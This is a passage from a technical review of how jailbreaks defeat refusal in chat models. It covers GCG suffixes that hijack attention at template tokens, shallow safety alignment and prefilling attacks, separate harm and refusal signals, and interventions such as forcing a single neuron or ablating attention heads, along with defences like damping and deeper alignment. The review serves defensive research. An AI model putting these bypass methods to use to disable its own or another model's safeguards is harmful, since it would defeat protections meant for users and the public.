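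The dominance score does not involve the refusal direction, so it is fairly independent evidence that doesn't require deciding in advance what refusal looks like inside the model. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a suffix that opposes refusal from one that fills the template tokens with something irrelevant. A long passage of poetry might dominate the output without making the model any more likely to answer a harmful request. The content of the suffix's contribution must matter as well as its size, which may explain some of the remaining 70 percent of the variance.

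### Damping the strongest contributions

If dominance helps cause jailbreaks, reducing it should make attacks fail more often. Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down the strongest 1 percent of contributions to the template tokens, and the attack success rate in three models fell from about 60 percent to between 9 and 24 percent.

The models lost little of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, which makes the defence more practical. It also makes it unlikely that they gave fewer harmful answers because they were badly damaged and gave fewer coherent answers of any kind.

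Damping may also help to separate dilution from opposition, which knockout cannot do. Knocking out attention to the suffix causes the head to redistribute that attention over the other tokens, including the request. Damping reduces the suffix's contribution without returning any attention to the request. The table applies both interventions to the invented head from earlier, with damping that cuts the suffix's contribution to a tenth.

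| Case | Refusal signal under attack | After knockout | After damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix dilutes the signal | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Suffix opposes the signal | 0.40 | 1.43 | 0.94 |

Knockout restores most of the original 1.6 in both cases, but damping helps only when the suffix opposes the signal. Damping works in the three real models, which suggests that suffixes do more than take attention away from the request. They probably also add information to the template tokens that works either against refusal or in favour of answering. This reading is plausible but unproven, because in a real network damping in one layer can change attention in the next.

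### Why the last few positions have so much influence

Safety training may explain why such a small part of the prompt matters so much. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call a model's safety alignment shallow if training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of its replies. "Shallow" here refers to positions in the reply, not to layers of the network.

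They measured the effect of training at each position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of a harmful answer before token $k$, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as its base model would have.

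A short refusal at the start is enough to make most replies safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base version of the model gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of these instructions, but when Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal, the figure fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the words. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent, so both base models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal.

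Training can therefore make a harmful answer $h$ very unlikely by changing only its first token. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \prod_{k>1} p(h_k \mid x, h_{<k})$$

If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, even when every other factor is unchanged. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always starts with a refusal hardly ever produces the openings that would expose the weakness.

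This fits the route that Ben-Tov and colleagues found. In a model with shallow alignment, safety training takes effect mostly through the computation at the last template token. A suffix that controls the attention output at that token acts at the position where the first word of the response is determined.

Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation by making the alignment deeper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through. They included ordinary instructions in the training data to keep the model useful. Its win rate on a standard test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

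| Attack | Success on original model | Success on deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, 330-instruction benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, benchmark from the original GCG study | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training nearly eliminated the success of prefilling attacks but reduced GCG's success by only half on one benchmark and by about 70 percent on the other. If suffixes worked only by producing an agreeing opening, we might expect both attacks' success to fall by similar amounts. The difference is consistent with the results of the knockout that Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated with the opening already in place. This evidence isn't conclusive, because GCG can search for a suffix that suits a particular model, while a prefilling attack uses fixed text.

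Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the first tokens are important. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. It rose to only 4.6 percent when they strongly limited how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of the reply, with much looser limits on later tokens.

The part of the reply that is critical for refusal is probably longer than a single token. In the prefilling study, Kwon added a direction associated with harm back into the model's activations during the attacked reply. Adding it over a short stretch, made up of the supplied words and about seven generated tokens, restored refusal in 41 percent of cases. Adding it over only the first half of that stretch restored refusal in 42 percent, compared with 6 percent for the second half and 9 percent for the first generated position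 alone. These results come from one small model.

The position of this stretch also depends on training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request, then a token marking its decision. The difference between this model and its counterpart without safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then disappeared. The last template tokens may matter less in such a model, so a route found in Gemma-2-2B may not exist in every chat model.

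### A narrow path and a wider mechanism

The suffix experiments locate a path by token position. Attention carries information from the suffix to the last few template tokens, and most successful attacks fail without this information. Locating refusal itself would require evidence about where the model detects harm and where it turns that detection into a refusal, and some of this processing happens before the path begins.

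Hu and colleagues traced refusal by copying activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones that differed only in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They did this in Qwen2.5-3B at each token position, three layers at a time, and repeated it on 40 pairs of prompts. Apart from the harmful word itself, copying was most likely to cause a refusal at the tokens right after it, in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token. The strongest signal therefore came from inside the request, where a later suffix cannot alter it.

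This earlier signal often persisted even when a GCG attack suppressed the signal at the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues trained a detector to recognize the earlier signal without using any GCG attacks as training examples, and it caught more than 85 percent of GCG attacks in several model families. At the threshold they used, the detector also flagged 10 percent of harmless prompts from a deliberately difficult test set. Yin and colleagues also found attention heads in the middle layers that kept responding to harm during successful attacks.

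The signal can be recovered even after an attack has succeeded. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. Harmful and harmless replies were easier to tell apart at these tokens than at the last token of the reply, and the distinction became clearer as the reply grew longer. A single token from the template was far more effective than a line break. Information about the harm had built up in the model as it wrote the answer, but had not made it refuse.

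A suffix can therefore exploit a narrow path even when the model represents harm at many other positions. The knockout and damping experiments show how GCG suffixes keep the information about harm from determining the reply, but they do not show that the template tokens, or the heads that write to them, compute the decision to refuse.

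## Whether different inputs disable the same mechanism

GCG suffixes, role-play prompts and persuasive rewrites can all stop a model from refusing. They may all disable the same mechanism, or each may exploit a different weakness. Two early findings seemed to conflict. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's internal representation of harm. By Kumar and Ahuja's account of that result, the model still represented the request as harmful in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues, however, found that an effective suffix lowered activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. They had derived that direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it should have reflected harm too.

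Both findings rest on narrow evidence. Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix on one model, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) point out in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that the other study covered only Vicuna and two types of jailbreak. The findings could therefore conflict because the models differ. Later work suggests a more useful explanation: the two studies measured different signals.

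### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token, a few positions later. Both tokens can draw on the whole request. A post of the same title explains that they chose this comparison because chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the template tokens, so refusal might form at those tokens.

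The researchers computed one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then compared the model's mistakes with these clusters. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, the pattern reversed. The activations therefore reflect the content of the request at the earlier position and what the model is about to do at the later one.

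The difference between the clusters gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models refuse harmless requests, so this test did not distinguish the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues then appended a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

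The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. A general push towards refusing would not make a model answer "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must carry something else. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request but also a word that this direction might make more likely anyway. A reader of the post objected that answering "No" is not really refusing. The reply accepted that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal words directly.

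The refusal signal was low overall for jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness clusters was 75 percent accurate, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

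This could resolve the original conflict. Arditi and colleagues usually took the refusal direction from the last template token, where activations reflect the coming reply. A suffix can suppress that signal and leave the model's representation of harm intact.

The harmfulness and refusal signals are more distinct at some layers than at others, though. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. A study that looks only at middle layers may therefore mistake a drop in harmfulness for a drop in refusal, or the reverse.

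### Harm features and refusal features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to separate the two signals. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the ten autoencoder features closest to the refusal direction at each layer, then kept the 20 across all layers with the largest estimated effect on the first word of a refusal. Forcing these features to negative values made both models answer harmful requests.

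The researchers repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the category-specific ones harm features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the activation of the refusal features by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama, while suppressing much larger random sets of features lowered it by 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama. Harm features therefore seem to help activate refusal features, as we would expect if recognizing harm leads to refusal.

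However, this method would also label a feature that responds to harm of any kind as a refusal feature, because it would appear in all seven categories.

To study jailbreaks, Yeo and colleagues used harmful requests that had been paraphrased to look harmless. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be openly harmful again, and kept the pairs where the model under study refused the open version. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised version.

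| Model | Outcome of the disguised request | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Model answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Model refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Model answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Model refused | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful jailbreaks lowered the refusal features much more than the harm features, which fits the account of Zhao, Huang and colleagues well. In Gemma, they lowered both substantially. A linear probe on the full activations, trained on plain harmful and harmless requests, classified 97 percent of the successful jailbreaks of Llama as harmful, but only about half of those of Gemma. The same kind of disguise can apparently leave more of the harm signal intact in one model than in another.

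Yeo and colleagues also wanted to test GCG suffixes but found them ineffective on both models. Ben-Tov and colleagues had obtained many effective ones for Gemma-2-2B, so the failure probably had more to do with the particular searches than with the model. Yeo and colleagues instead used AdvSuffixes, a set of readable suffixes that present a request as fiction or satire. These lowered the refusal features by 72 percent in Gemma and 35 percent in Llama.

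In one Gemma example, most of the drop in the refusal features came at the word that marked the request as fictional. After that word, suppressing the harm features had little further effect. The suffix and the harm features may affect refusal through the same mechanism, or the refusal features may already have been too low to fall much further. We can't infer much about GCG from either explanation, because a fictional framing, unlike a string of gibberish, has an obvious meaning that could change how the model interprets the request.

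### The case for one shared mechanism

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, make the broadest claim for a common mechanism. They tested 400 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using four attacks: GCG, PAIR (in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request), AutoDAN (a genetic search for jailbreak prompts) and a set of human-written templates. For each attack, they averaged the change in activations over successful attempts. In every model, all four average changes pointed away from refusal, with much higher similarity than a random baseline.

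They then tested whether the attacks needed this change. During each attack, they reset the projection onto the refusal direction to its average for the same kind of harmful request without an attack:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} + \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{t \in H} (\hat{r} \cdot x(t))\,\hat{r}$$

Here $x$ is the activation under attack, $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and $H$ is the set of original harmful requests. The reset sharply reduced the success of all four attacks, and the researchers saw no loss in reply quality.

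Resetting the projection gives stronger evidence than adding the refusal direction, which makes a model refuse almost anything. If an attack had left the projection at its normal level, the reset would have changed little and the attack would still have worked. Most of the successful attacks therefore depended on lowering the projection. But Yu and colleagues defined the intervention for every layer, so it does not show where each attack first took effect. The average change can also hide variation. If half of an attack's successes lowered the projection by 10 and the other half did not lower it at all, the average drop would be 5.

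Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, role-play, requests for a poem and requests split into parts. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector" by averaging the difference between activations with and without the jailbreak at the last token of the instruction.

In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types had average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. A vector for an unsuccessful jailbreak (translation into Italian) and one for happiness were much less similar to the rest. Even with these similarities, the attacks could still differ substantially. Suppose each vector has length one and combines a shared part of length 0.7 with a part of its own that is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other vectors' own parts. Any two vectors would then have a similarity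 of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, although about half of each vector's squared length would be specific to one attack.

The researchers also subtracted each vector from the model's activations during jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, most of a different type from the one used to derive the vector. The vector from GCG suffixes, which are gibberish, stopped every jailbreak tested on two Vicuna models and Qwen1.5-14B, including those written in ordinary language. Most other vectors left fewer than 10 percent of the jailbreaks working, while random vectors of the same length left 57 to 71 percent.

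Part of this effect may be a general push towards refusal. A jailbreak vector usually points away from harmfulness, so subtracting it strengthens the harm signal whether or not the attack had weakened it. The intervention worked best in Qwen, but it was not very precise there, since it also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery removed the harmfulness direction from each vector and repeated the experiment to find out how much of the transfer came from harmfulness.

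| Model | Jailbreaks still working, full vector | Jailbreaks still working, harmfulness removed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT-7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 58.3% |

Removing the harmfulness direction made the vectors much less effective in every model here except MPT. They still worked better than random vectors, so the jailbreaks seem to share something else. One candidate is the refusal signal, which this procedure would not fully remove if refusal has its own direction.

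A larger drop in the harmfulness signal also did not reliably make a jailbreak more successful. Asking for a poem lowered the signal more than almost any other method, but it worked on only 33 percent of requests to Vicuna-13B. One role-play prompt lowered the signal much less in Qwen but worked on 96 percent of requests.

### The case for several mechanisms

An average over many jailbreaks can miss features that matter for only one type. Kirch and colleagues (2025) looked for such features, including non-linear ones, which depend on combinations of activations that no single direction can capture. According to *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Kirch and colleagues found that linear directions captured a shift common to many jailbreaks, but that different attack types also produced distinct patterns. This is a reason for caution about any test that measures only one direction,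 as the studies by Yu and colleagues and by Ball and colleagues do.

*JailbreakScope* examines the question in attention heads, using seven types of attack on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers ranked heads by how much their output directly raised the scores of refusal words relative to agreeing words. In Llama-2-7B, one head stood out for refusal and another for agreement, both in late layers. The table gives their average activity, scaled so that the refusal head's activity is 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's is 1 on harmless ones.

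| Input to Llama-2-7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved prompt templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The attacks affected this model's refusal and agreement heads differently. GCG left the refusal head fully active and raised the agreement head's activity, GPTFuzz did almost the opposite, and DeepInception affected both. These results don't fit the general pattern that He, Wang and colleagues see, in which all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreeing ones.

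They also report that a combined measure of head activity correlates with how harmless a probe rated the prompt, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. The measure adds the change in agreement to the change in refusal, so different profiles can produce similar totals. With the averages above, GCG scores (0.98 − 1) + (1 − 1.00) = −0.02 and GPTFuzz scores (0.07 − 1) + (1 − 0.28) = −0.21. A plain harmful request scores −1.02 and DeepInception scores 0.90. A strong correlation with this total is therefore compatible with several mechanisms.

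Timing explains some of the variation. In several successful jailbreaks, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway. In one such AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few words, and then its activity faded. For these attacks, activations at the end of the prompt correctly predict the initial refusal but not the later failure.

The profiles also differed between models. DeepInception reduced the refusal head's activity to 0.10 in Llama-2-7B, but only to 0.70 in the 13B version. The researchers measured the heads without removing them, and many other heads and MLPs contribute to the overall refusal signal, so that signal could have dropped even when the refusal head stayed fully active.

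Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal signals during successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and found that different attacks affected them differently. They used layer 27, where the two directions are most distinct. DAN, a role-play attack, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal, but the refusal signal at the end of the prompt remained active. If the PAIR result is right, a jailbreak can succeed without a low refusal signal at that point.

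The PAIR result seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR moved activations away from refusal. The two studies used different versions of Llama 3, but the layers they examined may matter more. Yu and colleagues illustrated the shift at layer 16, much closer to the depth at which harmfulness and refusal have nearly the same direction, so a loss of harmfulness could have looked like a loss of refusal. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

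Chua and colleagues left out GCG and relied on Arditi and colleagues' analysis of a single suffix, so we still don't know whether optimized suffixes disable the same mechanism as other inputs.

Attacks in other languages show a similar split. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated and altered 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages. For languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Hindi, probes could still detect harm when the models complied, but the signal was too weak to trigger refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' performance fell to near chance in late layers, which suggests the models had lost the harm signal itself. Writing some languages in Latin letters instead of their own script had a comparable effect. None of these prompts came from an optimizer, but they show that refusal can fail at more than one stage.

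Evidence from plots of activations is weaker. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, used principal component analysis to plot activations from Llama-3.1-8B for seven families of jailbreak along the three directions in which the data varied most. The families occupied different regions and partly overlapped with harmless prompts.

Jailbreaks in separate regions may still disable the same mechanism. They differ in length, format and language, and these differences may account for most of the variation. If two jailbreak families are 50 units apart because of their format, and both have moved 5 units away from refusal, the plot will show two distant clusters and may not show the shared movement. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the plots cannot establish whether a shared safety direction exists.

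### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja avoid averages. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It looks for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that would bring back the refusal. Each change resets one sparse-autoencoder feature at one token to its value in the original request.

Trying every combination of feature and token would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each change from the gradient:

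$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) \cdot v\right] \left[(h_{o,i} - h_i) \cdot v\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, $h_{o,i}$ is the activation at the matching token of the original request, and $v$ is the direction of a feature. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the predictions for the first reply token after the jailbreak, $p_j$, and after the original request, $p_o$. The first bracket estimates how strongly the feature affects this divergence, and the second measures how much the feature would change. LOCA makes the change with the most negative score, recalculates the scores, and repeats. On 200 jailbreaks, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81.

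On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of 6 to 8 changes in early layers. It needed about 9 to 12 on two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B, mostly in later layers. Two earlier methods that choose features by averaging over tokens often failed even with 20 changes. Recalculating scores after each change and choosing a specific token both contributed to LOCA's improvement over these methods.

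The token positions suggest that harm signals from the request collect at punctuation and template tokens, much as sentiment does. The most effective changes shifted from the request's tokens towards the template tokens in deeper layers. In Llama's early layers, LOCA chose words and punctuation about equally. In the middle layers, it chose almost only punctuation. Kumar and Ahuja count template tokens as punctuation, but some of the chosen tokens were still inside the request. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern.

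Llama received one AutoDAN prompt that contained an instruction to act in a special developer mode, followed by a question about obtaining illegal weapons. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template token, and the other weakened a feature for harmless programming requests at a punctuation mark. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt had suppressed the signal of harm and made the request resemble an ordinary programming task. The explanation of the same prompt at layer 3 was less satisfying because it took five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature associated mostly with harmless questions, which should not have helped restore refusal.

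LOCA counts refusal as restored when the first token of the reply matches the first token of the original refusal. This test can be wrong because the refusal and the jailbroken reply already began with the same word in 10 percent of the pairs for Llama and 5.5 percent for Gemma-2-2B. Some jailbreaks asked the model to refuse first and then give a second, unrestricted answer. Others asked for numbered sections, so the reply began with the Roman numeral "I", which is also the first word of "I cannot". A check of complete replies on 50 Llama examples confirmed that LOCA did better than the earlier methods, but the individual explanations concern only the first token.

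A different explanation for each prompt also does not show that the mechanisms differ. Many autoencoder features could contribute to the same refusal direction, and a search for the smallest set could choose different ones each time. Kumar and Ahuja found some evidence for this in a control experiment, where LOCA worked about as well when they matched tokens of the jailbreak to random tokens of the original request. They suspect that most tokens in the original carry a similar safety signal, so nearly any of them can supply the signal the jailbreak lacks.

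### Different causes can meet at one signal

Much of this evidence fits together if refusal involves several steps. The model first detects harm, then attention carries that information to the template tokens, where it contributes to a refusal signal. A jailbreak could then interfere at any step and still produce the same drop in that signal.

In an invented model, a harmful request produces a harm signal of 10. The refusal signal is the share of the harm signal that attention passes on, normally all of it, minus any opposing signal from added text. The model refuses if the refusal signal is greater than its tendency to agree, which is normally 5. The last two columns show what happens if a researcher resets the harm signal or the refusal signal to 10.

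| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Tendency to agree | Reply after resetting harm | Reply after resetting refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 5 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Rewriting that hides the harm | 3 | 3 | 5 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Suffix that draws 70% of attention away | 10 | 3 | 5 | Answer | Refusal |
| Added text that opposes refusal by 7 | 10 | 3 | 5 | Answer | Refusal |
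| Prompt that strengthens agreement | 10 | 10 | 12 | Answer | Answer |

The first three attacks have different causes, but each lowers the refusal signal from 10 to 3. A researcher who measured only that signal would find one mechanism, and resetting the signal would defeat all three attacks. Only the rewriting also changes the harm signal, which a researcher would have to measure separately. This could explain why Yu and colleagues find a common mechanism, while Zhao, Huang and colleagues find jailbreaks that leave the recognition of harm intact. The attention hijacking observed with GCG suffixes would be one of the early causes of the drop in the refusal signal.

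The last attack does not fit the pattern, because it never lowers the refusal signal. PAIR in the experiment by Chua and colleagues and GCG in Llama-2-7B may be real examples of such an attack, although the GCG evidence comes from a single head. Jailbreaks in which the model first refuses and then complies are another exception, because the failure happens after the prompt has ended. A common late signal probably explains many jailbreaks, but the evidence is too mixed to say it explains all of them.

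The shared signal could also span several directions. Researchers have found multiple refusal directions without using any jailbreaks, and different attacks could reduce activation along different combinations of them.

### A comparison that would separate the accounts

To distinguish between the accounts, researchers would have to test several kinds of attack on the same requests and model, and intervene at more than one stage. For each successful attack, they could reset either the harm signal at the end of the original request or the refusal signal at the last template token to its value for the same request without the attack. An average from other requests would be less suitable because it could raise the signal above its normal level and force a refusal without reversing the attack's effect.

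If all the attacks share an early mechanism, resetting the harm signal should stop all of them. If they have separate causes that later converge on a shared mechanism, resetting the harm signal should stop only some, while resetting the refusal signal should stop all. If the mechanisms are separate throughout, neither reset should stop every attack. Suffixes leave activations at the original request's tokens unchanged, so a reset at those tokens would do nothing. The researchers would also need to follow the signal through the suffix to the template.

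Researchers could use LOCA to run a more detailed version of the test, by finding the changes that stop a GCG suffix on one request and applying them to a role-play attack on the same request. If the changes also stopped the role-play attack in the middle layers but not in the early ones, that would support separate causes with a common late signal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that jailbreak vectors worked much less well in Qwen's early and late layers than in its middle layers, which fits this prediction. But steering generally works best in middle layers, so they would have needed to compare jailbreaks with an unrelated behaviour to show that the pattern is specific to jailbreaks.

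A study of whether different inputs disable the same mechanism should include many optimized suffixes, both successful and unsuccessful. Most of the evidence for separate mechanisms comes from readable prompts, and a role-play prompt differs from a GCG suffix in meaning, length and format as well as in how it affects refusal.

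## Checking claims of localization by intervening on the model

Experiments with suffixes start from an input, so their findings about refusal depend on which attacks the search finds. Researchers can check a claim of localization independently by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the network. If a small set of neurons, heads, directions or weights carries refusal, changing that set should affect refusal much more than changing other parts of similar size.

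The results of these interventions seem to conflict. Changing one neuron can stop a large model from refusing, but other experiments have found several refusal directions, features that take over when others are removed, and a model in which removing a direction hardly affects refusal. Much of the conflict comes from treating three different claims as one.

### Sufficiency, necessity and redundancy

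An intervention is sufficient to disable refusal if making it stops the model from refusing. A part of the model is necessary for refusal if removing its contribution stops the model from refusing. Several parts are redundant if the model still refuses after any one of them is removed, because the rest are enough.

The difference matters because researchers can do more to a neuron than remove it. The table shows the refusal signal in three invented models after each of three interventions. Each model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 5, and a harmful request normally produces a signal of 10.

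| How the model produces the signal | One neuron set to 0 | One neuron forced to −6 | All neurons set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron adds 10 | 0 (answers) | −6 (answers) | 0 (answers) |
| Ten neurons add 1 each | 9 (refuses) | 3 (answers) | 0 (answers) |
| One neuron adds 10, and a backup adds 10 if the first adds less than 5 | 10 (refuses) | 4 (answers) | 0 (answers) |

Forcing one neuron to −6 stops refusal in all three models, although only the first has a neuron that is necessary for refusal. In the second model, forcing any of the ten neurons to −6 stops refusal, but none of them computes the decision. Setting a neuron to zero distinguishes the first model from the other two. To tell the second from the third, researchers would have to ablate one neuron and check whether the others change.

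### Forcing one neuron

In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) make the boldest claim about a single component. They studied seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. In each model, they looked for MLP neurons that were much more active on harmful prompts than harmless ones and strongly affected the probability of refusal. They then held one such neuron at a constant value throughout the prompt and the reply.

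On 100 harmful requests not used in the search, the models answered coherently, without refusing, an average of 91.7 percent of the time. Removing the refusal direction at every layer did only slightly better, at 93.1 percent. The constant value lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 8.8 percentage points on average and by 18.2 in the largest model. A gentler version, which depends on how strongly each prompt activates the neuron, lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 points and still succeeded 90.4 percent of the time.

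Kazemi and colleagues used the same procedure to pick individual coordinates of the residual stream. The best coordinate reached only 45 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and 39 percent on Qwen3-8B, so forcing just any single number in the network does not produce the effect.

But the constant always had the opposite sign from the neuron's usual activity on harmful prompts and was several times larger. The gentler version also pushes the neuron far outside its usual range on harmful prompts. Both interventions therefore resemble the −6 column in the table, not the column in which one neuron is set to zero. They show that pushing a single neuron far enough can make refusal fail in each model, but not that the neuron is necessary for refusal. The claim by Kazemi and colleagues that individual neurons mediate safety goes further than this evidence.

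Their own results give a reason for doubt, because Qwen3-14B has at least three neurons that can each disable refusal. These neurons are in different layers, so they could form a chain in which each passes the signal to the next, or they could all add to one signal independently. Each neuron might be necessary in a chain, but possibly none is if they contribute independently. Resetting each neuron to its average value on harmless prompts would test necessity better than forcing it to an extreme.

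The neurons do carry a lot of information about harm. On a test that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the activity of the Llama-3.1-8B neuron separated the two almost as well as Llama Guard 3 (areas under the curve of 0.969 and 0.975, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But in ordinary text, the neurons in four of the Qwen models responded most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material. Forcing these neurons could get the models to answer a much wider range of requests, which fits the idea that forcing a neuron changes a general refusal signal to which it is only one contributor.

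Kazemi and colleagues also found that the same neurons already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base versions of four Qwen3 models, before safety training. In three of these base models, the neurons responded at the harmful words, whereas in the chat models they responded at the template tokens. Safety training therefore seems to have connected existing harm detectors to refusal instead of creating new ones.

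Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction of OLMo-3-7B with the corresponding direction in its base model. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, so most of the refusal direction was new, although the similarity was still a little over twice the level that matched random directions rarely exceed. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and the previous finding can both hold if pretraining teaches a model to detect harm and post-training builds most of the path from detection to refusal. However, the two findings come from different models.

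### Attention heads and how researchers remove them

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ablated each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat separately. Removing most of them made almost no difference. When the researchers ablated the most influential head for each harmful request, the share of requests the model answered rose from 4 to 64 percent, and in Vicuna-7B from 27 to 55 percent. Ablating safety heads had little effect on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

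These results depend heavily on what "ablate" means. A head normally adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Zhou and colleagues changed this output in two ways:

$$\text{uniform attention: } \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} W_O W_V x_j \qquad\qquad \text{silencing: } \epsilon \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$$

Uniform attention makes the head weigh every earlier token equally, so it can no longer pick out the harmful ones. Silencing multiplies the head's output by a very small number $\epsilon$, so it adds almost nothing.

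When the researchers chose one to five heads for a whole set of harmful requests, making their attention uniform raised the attack success rate on Llama-2 by 58 to 72 percentage points, while silencing them changed it by between −1 and +3 points. When they chose heads separately for each request, silencing raised the rate by 3 to 45 points.

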